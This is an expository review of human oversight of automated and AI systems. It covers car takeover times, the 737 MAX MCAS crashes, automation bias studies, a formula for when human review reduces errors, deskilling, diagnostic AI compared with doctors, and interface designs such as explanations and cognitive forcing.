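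The roles also form a single scale, so they share some of the older scale's problems. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start it and to change how the collaboration itself works. A user might let an agent carry out tasks and break them into parts, but never change how the collaboration works. A higher level is also not necessarily more dangerous. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself once a user has clicked "approve" poses similar risks to one that needs no click. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nonetheless adopts the five roles and asks for stricter governance at the higher ones. That seems a reasonable starting point, provided that nobody treats level 4 as safe just because a human gives approval.

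### Handover

People and machines can share a task by working on it together, or trade it, so that one side does all of it and then the other does. Handover is the trade back to the person, usually when the machine reaches its limits. An experimental robot arm at MIT in the 1970s already had a separate operating state for handover. While the computer moved the robot arm, the operator's control arm stayed where she had left it, so the system had to resolve the mismatch between the two positions before she could continue. When a driver takes over from an automated car, the mismatch is between the current traffic and what she remembers from before she started reading.

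If a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) warns its driver 7 seconds before it reaches a blocked lane, the obstacle is 210 metres away. In that distance she has to notice the warning, look up, understand what is wrong, choose between braking and steering, and act.

Braking uses up part of the distance. On a dry road, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that loses 8 metres per second of speed every second needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. That leaves 154 metres, which gives the driver 5.1 seconds before she must brake. On a wet road, where the car might slow only half as quickly, it needs about 113 metres to stop, and she has a little over 3 seconds.

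*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control, but the means for different experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers watching the road and about 6 seconds for those reading a magazine. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers more than 750 metres.

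People hurry when they see danger, so those figures are too pessimistic in implying that the typical driver with a magazine would hit the obstacle even on a dry road. But when Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning, those with less time responded sooner but generally drove worse. The time a driver takes to touch the wheel or the brake doesn't show whether she has understood the situation.

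An average is therefore a poor basis for choosing the warning time, because the drivers who crash will mostly come from the slow end. Nor can the designer simply warn everyone 26 seconds ahead, since the car would have to recognise trouble three-quarters of a kilometre away. What a designer can do is to make the car slow down and stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. A car that can't do this depends on her for its safety and should not invite her to read. (Who is liable if she fails to respond is a legal question.)

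### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

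In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights a false sensor reading set off MCAS, an automated system that pushed the nose down while the aircraft was climbing normally. The pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds after they let go.

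Shneiderman blames excessive automation. In his account, the designers of MCAS believed that it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual control. On the four stages of automation, one sensor gathered the information, and the software did the analysing, deciding and acting. On the ten levels, MCAS would be around 8 or 9, since it acted without notifying the crew. But it automated very little of the flying, so "excessive" describes the conditions under which it operated better than how much it automated. It had strong authority over the tail, relied on a single sensor, and operated without the crew knowing that it existed.

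The pilots could, however, override the automated system. Two cockpit switches cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and using them was part of an existing emergency procedure for a tail that moves by itself. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. A reviewer who checked only whether a human could override the system would therefore have approved it.

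The Lion Air crew lacked a quick way to recognise which emergency they had. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and caused disagreements between the instruments, so MCAS's movements were one symptom among several. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later reported that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

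Telling pilots about MCAS did not fully solve the problem either. Boeing informed airlines about it after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew did use the cut-off switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the hand wheel that adjusts it. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The crashes were largely failures of the machine, since a second sensor would probably have prevented both, and Boeing's redesign does compare the two sensors. Boeing also limited MCAS to a single push each time the angle becomes too steep, kept that push weak enough for pilots to counter by pulling back on the control column, and added simulator training. These last three changes redistribute authority and information between pilots and the machine, and they would still help if both sensors failed together.

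### Authority, information and time

These cases support the rule that authority should come with the information and time needed to use it. A driver with 3 seconds to understand a hazard should not be the only safeguard against it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any human can react, which makes the traders' authority meaningless. The rule applies to machines too. MCAS had plenty of time, but it relied on a single sensor, which gave it too little information for the authority it had.

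The rule can go wrong because a designer can satisfy it either by moving the authority or by supplying what is missing. For example, a manufacturer could leave a system out of the manual and then argue that pilots know too little to overrule it. So the rule has to cover what people could know with a reasonable design, as well as what they know now. Design also partly determines how much time people have to act. Shneiderman notes that market managers can often repair the damage from a sudden crash caused by trading algorithms if they have adequate logs of the trades. When people can undo an action, they can still use their authority after it happens, so a fast machine needs less supervision beforehand.

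Sometimes neither the person nor the machine qualifies for control. If a car's sensors fail in fog while its driver is asleep, the rule gives control to nobody. The rule is then useful only as a reason to design the car to avoid that situation, for example by preventing the automated mode from starting in fog.

Giving control to whoever has the best information and the most time to decide also fails where authority rests on something other than competence. An ignition lock rightly stops a driver who has been drinking, even if she knows exactly where she is going and has all evening to get there. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it and has had longer to think. The decision is hers because it is her body, and a system that gave it to whoever had the best information would take away her right to decide, even if the resulting choice was good.

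## How people rely on automated advice

A person with the right to decide still has to judge how much weight to give a machine's suggestion. The radiologist using the CT tool makes that judgement on every scan, often within seconds, and she may never learn whether she got it right.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka defined in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a late-1990s report to NASA. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite other evidence. A radiologist makes one if a detection tool mistakes a harmless calcium deposit for blood and she diagnoses a bleed that a careful look at the image would have ruled out. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The radiologist makes one if the tool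 misses a faint bleed and she does too, though she would have spotted it without the tool.

Complacency concerns attention, so a radiologist can be complacent without making any mistake. After a month of accurate results from an automated tool, she may spend five seconds on each unflagged scan instead of thirty. If the tool misses nothing, no patient suffers and the hospital's error count looks excellent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on how people divide their attention among competing tasks. The distinction still matters to an auditor, who can find automation bias by counting mistakes but may not notice complacency until the tool fails.

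Under-reliance means rejecting good advice. The radiologist who dismissed a correct flag after a dozen false ones relied on the tool too little, though her suspicion was understandable because about a third of its flags were wrong.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A radiologist using an automated tool can't simply decide to do this, because she doesn't know when she reads a scan whether the tool is right. The hospital can measure her reliance only afterwards, on patients whose true condition has become clear. How often she agrees with the tool is a poor substitute for that measurement. Suppose the tool is right on 98% of scans and she agrees with it on 98%. She may have corrected every mistake, or she may have accepted every mistake and overruled the tool on an equal number of scans that it had read correctly.

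Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: a person takes over when the system fails, detects its errors, or achieves "synergy" with it, so that the two together do better than either alone. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, because the person has to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone.

### The cockpit experiments

Skitka asked 80 students to fly eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges were always accurate.

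Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

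The students underrated the aid, estimating that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. They often failed to check it even though they believed it was wrong almost one time in five, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they didn't check. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in a tool may therefore learn little about whether they check its results.

The aid also raised their overall score from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67, because it helped with the other 88 events. An airline should buy it if every event matters equally, but probably not if the unannounced events are engine fires.

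Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of aircraft with electronic displays, rather than students. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. An investigator who asks a pilot or a radiologist why she followed the machine should allow for such false memories.

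Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation did not announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, plausibly because an instruction on the screen gives a trained person something to check.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions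 and included far more of them than a good tool would produce.

### When does review help?

These experiments show that reviewers miss errors. A reviewer's value also depends on how often she overrules the machine when it is right.

Take a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, and let *p* be the share of its answers that are wrong. The reviewer overrides a share *d* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a right one spoils it. The errors that remain are those she failed to catch plus those she introduced:

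final error rate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the tool reads 10,000 scans with *p* = 2%, which gives 200 errors, and the radiologist catches 60% of them.

| Share of right answers she overrides (*f*) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final errors | Share of her overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 | n/a |
| 2% | 120 | 196 | 276 | 38% |
| 1.22% | 120 | 120 | 200 | 50% |
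| 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 129 | 71% |

When a tool for reading scans gives 49 right answers for every wrong one, a radiologist who checks its answers can increase the number of errors by more than a third, even if she catches most of its mistakes and leaves 98% of its correct answers alone. The tool gives so many correct answers that wrongly overriding 2% of them adds more errors than she removes.

Review helps when the final error rate is lower than *p*. Subtracting *p* from both sides and rearranging gives

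*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*, or *d*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

She must correct more answers than she spoils, so more than half of her overrides must be right. At *p* = 2%, she must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. A hospital can check whether most of her overrides were right by following up the scans on which she and the tool disagreed, without knowing *p*, *d* or *f*. This won't show how many of the tool's errors she failed to override, but those errors would also have happened without her.

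When there are many possible answers, as in most diagnosis, a person who overrides wrong advice must also find the right answer to correct the error. A doctor might instead replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The formula gives every error equal weight. In the invented example from the earlier sections, the CT tool analysed 1,000 scans, flagged 45 clean ones and missed five bleeds, which makes 50 errors. The radiologist spotted one of the missed bleeds but dismissed ten correct flags. Suppose she also cleared 40 of the 45 false flags and raised no false alarms of her own. That leaves five false alarms and 14 missed bleeds. Her review has cut total errors from 50 to 19 but almost tripled the missed bleeds.

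If a missed bleed does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the harm without her review is 45 + (5 × 20) = 145 units. With her review it is 5 + (14 × 20) = 285. Her review removes 40 false alarms but adds nine misses, so it does more harm than good if a miss is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

More generally, if a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, she should dismiss a flag only when the chance that it is false exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1), or about 95% when *k* = 20. She should also act on a suspicion about an unflagged scan even if the chance of a bleed is only a little over 5%. A hospital might therefore let her add a finding on her own but ask for a second opinion before she dismisses one. Where treating a healthy patient is dangerous, *k* is lower and the two thresholds are closer together.

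If reviewers have no agreed figure for *k*, each will apply her own, so two radiologists with equally good eyesight may override the tool at quite different rates.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked several hundred online workers to predict whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. American courts already use algorithms to help with this decision. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's. Seeing the score raised their estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. A single value of *d* or *f* can hide such a pattern, since a reviewer may correct errors for one group and introduce them for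 another. Online workers lack a judge's training and responsibilities, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a courtroom.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

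The result depended largely on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified bird species correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Someone who can barely spot a fake review has little basis for judging whether the AI's verdict is right.

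People in these experiments often had no special expertise, and averages over such different tasks predict little about a particular hospital. Most of the results concerned decisions. Combinations of people and machines did relatively better in the roughly one in ten results that concerned creating something, such as text or images.

How to judge a doctor's use of AI depends on the alternatives. If a law or professional duty requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the relevant comparison is with the doctor alone, and AI usually helps. If the hospital could let the software decide, it should compare the doctor using AI with the software alone. In these experiments, adding a doctor did not, on average, improve on the software.

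### Experiments with language models

Experiments with language models have found both over-reliance and under-reliance among doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, which suggests that the doctors who had it relied on it too little, although some may also have asked it poor questions.

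A year later, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite failure in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, and gave them six written cases with advice from a newer model, GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice. The training evidently didn't fully protect them from bad advice, but because every doctor had taken it, the experiment can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

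The two results are compatible. A doctor may ignore a correct suggestion because it conflicts with a diagnosis she has already made, then accept a wrong one when she has no firm view. Telling her to trust AI more, or less, would fix one error but make the other more likely.

When members of the public use automated advice, some accuracy is lost before they receive any advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Language models given the same descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Some users left out important symptoms, and others got the right suggestion from the model but did not include it in their answer.

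All of these models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, which lowers *p*. But *d* and *f* describe the people, and a newer model might raise or lower either of them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves an operator with the hardest part of the job and little practice for it. If so, better machines can make supervision harder. The operator steps in less often, so her skills fade further. When she does step in, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal operation demands.

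Bainbridge drew on studies of people who run industrial processes to support the claim that skills fade. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. A former expert who has spent years only watching may perform like the novice, and may also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day depended on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which the next generation would not have.

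Monitoring an automated system is also difficult, because even a motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to stay alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" when a company has automated a decision because human judgement isn't good enough, since there is then no obvious reason to expect the operator to recognise a bad decision.

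The review formula leads to a similar irony even if the reviewer loses no skill. In the next table, only the tool changes. The reviewer is still the better of the two radiologists, who catches 60% of errors and overrides 0.5% of correct answers.

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 10,000 scans without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 445 |
| 2% | 200 | 129 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 54 |

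Her review stops helping when the tool's error rate falls below about 0.8%. In practice she would probably overrule a better tool less often and so overturn fewer right answers, but she would also look less carefully and catch fewer wrong ones. The hospital would find it hard to tell which effect was larger, because a tool with an error rate of 0.1% would make only ten errors in 10,000 scans.

Bainbridge's claim that the operator gets the hardest cases is the easiest part of her argument to dispute, because a case that is hard for the machine need not be hard for a person. Software may misread a scan because the patient moved or has a metal clip in the skull, and a radiologist might recognise either at a glance. The bird experiment depended on this sort of difference. Checking can also be easier than doing, since a radiologist can often confirm a bleed in a spot the tool has outlined faster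 than she could have found it. The monitoring task is impossible only when the operator has no independent way to check the answer.

Practice can also slow the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or, failing that, train on simulators. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge also pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, which could offset some of what a buyer hoped to save on staff.

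### Deskilling

The most direct evidence on deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors' skill is measured partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight adenomas. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

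| Period | Software in use | Examinations | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The rate with the software was also lower than the old rate without it, though one might expect it to be at least as high if the doctors had merely grown dependent on the software. A change in the patients or the workload could therefore explain part of the drop. The study gives good reason to run a controlled trial, but it is a weak basis for estimating how fast doctors lose skill.

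Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that beginners who learn a task with AI may not develop the knowledge they would need to supervise it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a similar concern in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by asking 52 software developers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who used the assistant to ask about concepts did better than those who had it write the code. Because the quiz came so soon, the study can't show whether the group that used AI would have caught up later.

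Losing skill lowers a reviewer's detection rate, *d*. In the example with 200 errors, the better radiologist reduced the total to 129. If her detection rate fell from 60% to 20% and nothing else changed, the total would be 209, slightly more than without her. Deskilling matters less when nobody needs the skill any longer, as with starting a car with a crank. But a hospital that names its radiologists as the fallback for a software outage still needs them to be able to read scans unaided.

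### When the AI alone outscores the doctor

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The journal *Science* published the results in October. Most medical AI takes in all of a patient's information at once and gives an answer. MAI-DxO starts with very little, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Using a simulated panel of medical experts, it chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers and revises its hypotheses as it goes.

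ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports a test of an AI system and generalist doctors on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 records of emergency admissions. One AI program supplied information from the record when the doctor or the system requested it, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. The system scored 83.2% on the journal cases and 80.3% on the emergency ones, while the doctors averaged 36.1% and 46.8%.

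*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised an earlier version of the test because the 21 doctors in it, who scored 20%, could not consult textbooks or colleagues. In the published study, doctors who could use reference materials scored 36.1%. The criticism therefore had some merit, but the gap is still 47 percentage points.

These scores compare doctors working alone with the system working alone. They don't measure what a doctor would add as a reviewer, but they do indicate how selective she would have to be. The system got about 51 of the 304 journal cases wrong. If we generously assume that a doctor could correct 36% of those, the same share that doctors solve overall, she would fix about 18. To improve on the system's score, she would have to make fewer than 18 of its 253 correct diagnoses wrong, which means leaving at least 93% of them unchanged. But she would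 get about 64% of cases wrong by herself, so she would often disagree with the system when it was right. If she replaced its diagnosis with her own every time they differed, the pair would get only 36% of cases right.

In cases like these, then, a generalist should almost never override the system merely because she would have made a different diagnosis. The most promising reason to override it is information that the system lacks. She might notice that the record belongs to another patient, that a reported symptom began after a new drug, or that the patient is far sicker than the notes suggest. She can check such facts without being better at diagnosis than the system.

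A simulation built from written records can't measure that contribution because it contains nothing beyond those records. The program playing the patient also answers from a complete file, while real patients forget things, play down their drinking or describe chest pain as indigestion. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients failed to predict the trouble that models had with real users. Every journal case was also eventually diagnosed, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. A system that is excellent at rare diseases might send too many of them for tests.

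The advantage extends beyond one company's test. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in Science, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a third study, in which leading models named the final diagnosis very accurately but were weaker at listing the alternatives worth considering, which a doctor would want to see when deciding whether to override a diagnosis.

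A hospital could learn what a doctor adds by running the system in the background on its own patients and recording its diagnosis and the doctor's before either could influence the other. It could then show her the system's diagnosis, note whether she changed her mind, and follow the patients until the correct diagnosis was reasonably clear. The hospital could then calculate *d* and *f* for real patients, including those about whom she knew something that wasn't in the record.

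## What the interface can change

If the hospital follows up its patients and finds that the radiologist dismisses too many correct flags, it could make the flags bigger and redder. She would probably then dismiss fewer correct flags, but she might also dismiss fewer false ones. In that case she would be relying on the software more without being any better at telling its good advice from its bad. An interface measure is worth having if it helps people follow right advice or reject wrong advice without an equal loss on the other side, and several popular measures fail that test.

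### The 2019 guidelines

The best-known list of such measures comes from Microsoft. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses about two decades of design advice into 18 rules, covering first use, ordinary use, mistakes and changes over time. Designers should make clear what a system can do, how well it does it and why it acted as it did. They should make it easy to summon, dismiss and correct, and tell users when it changes. Horvitz, who built the LookOut email program, was a co-author, and the list reflects his concern with timing and how much interruptions disrupt users throughout.

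The rules suited the products of their time, such as navigation apps, music recommenders and voice assistants, but they fit generative systems less well. Jerry and colleagues point out that the rules cover single interactions and leave open how to enforce oversight across a system that produces text in several stages. For example, a designer can learn from them how a correction button should work, but not which drafts must wait for human review.

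Two of the rules are also harder to follow now. A navigation app can show users how accurate its arrival times are, but no single figure describes the accuracy of a chatbot that answers questions about both house plants and drug doses. The advice to do less when in doubt assumes that a system can detect when its answer is uncertain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty.

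The list also favours ease throughout. Many of the experiments since then have tested the opposite idea, that some steps should take more effort.

### Showing confidence

If the CT software reports 95% confidence about one scan and 55% about another, the radiologist can spend her time on the second. This works only if the figures are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the scans with a score of 80% show a bleed, and if she can do something useful with the doubtful scans. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but their decisions were no better, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

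Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested confidence displays for chatbots on 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer, right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. This small effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. Because the signs were unrelated to accuracy, the experiment can't show whether accurate ones would help, but it suggests that people wouldn't give them much attention.

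One reason may be that users interpret confidence scores differently. In interviews with eight users, some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to, even though the score is meant to help users decide when to check.

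*Referential Uncertainty* also reports that expressing doubt in words made people less likely to accept advice without making them more accurate. General warnings may do even less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

### Explanations and sources

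An explanation is supposed to help people check an AI system's advice, but it can also persuade them to accept the advice without checking it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from the American law school admission test. The workers received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the system's answer and confidence score, while others also saw an explanation, such as the phrases in the review that supported the answer.

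On the beer reviews, workers who saw only the AI's answer and score were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when one of the researchers wrote them by hand. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made workers more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Such an explanation includes only the reasons for that answer, so it might highlight "delicious" as evidence that a review is positive even if the next sentence says the beer was flat.

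Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by also showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. Workers then followed the AI's advice less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve, since they still had to find the right answer themselves.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the test with a language model. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with the help of responses generated with GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help.

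| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised agreement with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Links to sources raised agreement when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as a designer would want, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their protection against wrong answers.

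Some explanations did help. People were more accurate when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, because they could see the problem without looking anything up. For example, one response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An outline around a suspect spot on a scan meets that condition, but a paragraph about why the spot is suspicious may not, and a link is no help if nobody has time to open it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer.

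### Asking for the person's judgement first

Cognitive forcing means designing a step so that people have to think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three versions. People either saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it, gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could then change it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the photographs.

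| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing (all three versions) | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, though people would have done better still without the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, and people found the forcing designs more complex. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people for a first answer over making them wait.

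On average, people also did worse with forcing when the AI was right, finding the correct ingredient in roughly 67% of those photographs, compared with 72% without it. That difference could be chance, but if the gain when the AI was wrong and the loss when it was right both held steady, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI erred on fewer than about one photograph in five. A hospital's tool should err much less often than that, so forcing would be worthwhile there only if the mistakes it prevents are more serious than the ones it causes.

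A trial found no significant overall difference in scores between doctors who consulted a language model from the start and doctors who recorded their own assessment first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its views with theirs. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85%, while those who recorded their own assessment first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% after. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better by about nine percentage points.

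GPT-4 was usually right on these cases, so the trial provides little evidence about how well assessing a case first protects a doctor against bad advice. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but the transcripts unexpectedly suggested that the answers influenced its analysis. A doctor may then mistake a repetition of her own view for an independent opinion. A simple remedy is to have the software produce its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

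### Delays and required reasons

A delay gives people time to think, but they may spend it doing something else. Su, Rimell and colleagues tested this in *Who Thinks First?* (2026) with 398 people writing a short essay about the four-day week. From the start, one group could ask a chatbot to write text. A second group could do this only after stating a position and one supporting argument. Each person in a third group had to wait as long as someone in the second group had, whatever they had written by then.

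Of the 60 people in the third group, the delay group, whose chatbot unlocked in time, only 22 had met the standard set for the second group, and 16 had not written a word. The second group, who had to state a position, sent the chatbot more messages than either of the other groups with one. Text copied from it made up 27% of their essays, compared with about 25% in the delay group and 47% in the group with immediate access, so a delay seems to be enough to reduce copying. In a later task without AI, the second group spotted errors in AI-written passages faster than the other two chatbot groups, and about as accurately as the delay group. Small differences between the second group and the delay group deserve little weight, because the researchers recruited the delay group separately and a software fault kept the chatbot locked for 14 of its members.

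Requiring users to explain their decisions has produced the most encouraging recent result. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), GPT-4.1 made eight suggestions on each student's research proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited invented studies, for example, and another misread a possible result. Among 129 students, those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason accepted 41% of the flawed ones, and just as many sound ones as the first group.

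Students took longer when they had to give reasons. Excluding those who accepted everything, the median time spent on the decisions was about five minutes with reasons required and two minutes without. Many of the reasons were thin, such as "worth adding", and some students gave the same three words for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Half of the advice was also bad, so suspicion was useful far more often than it would be with a good tool.

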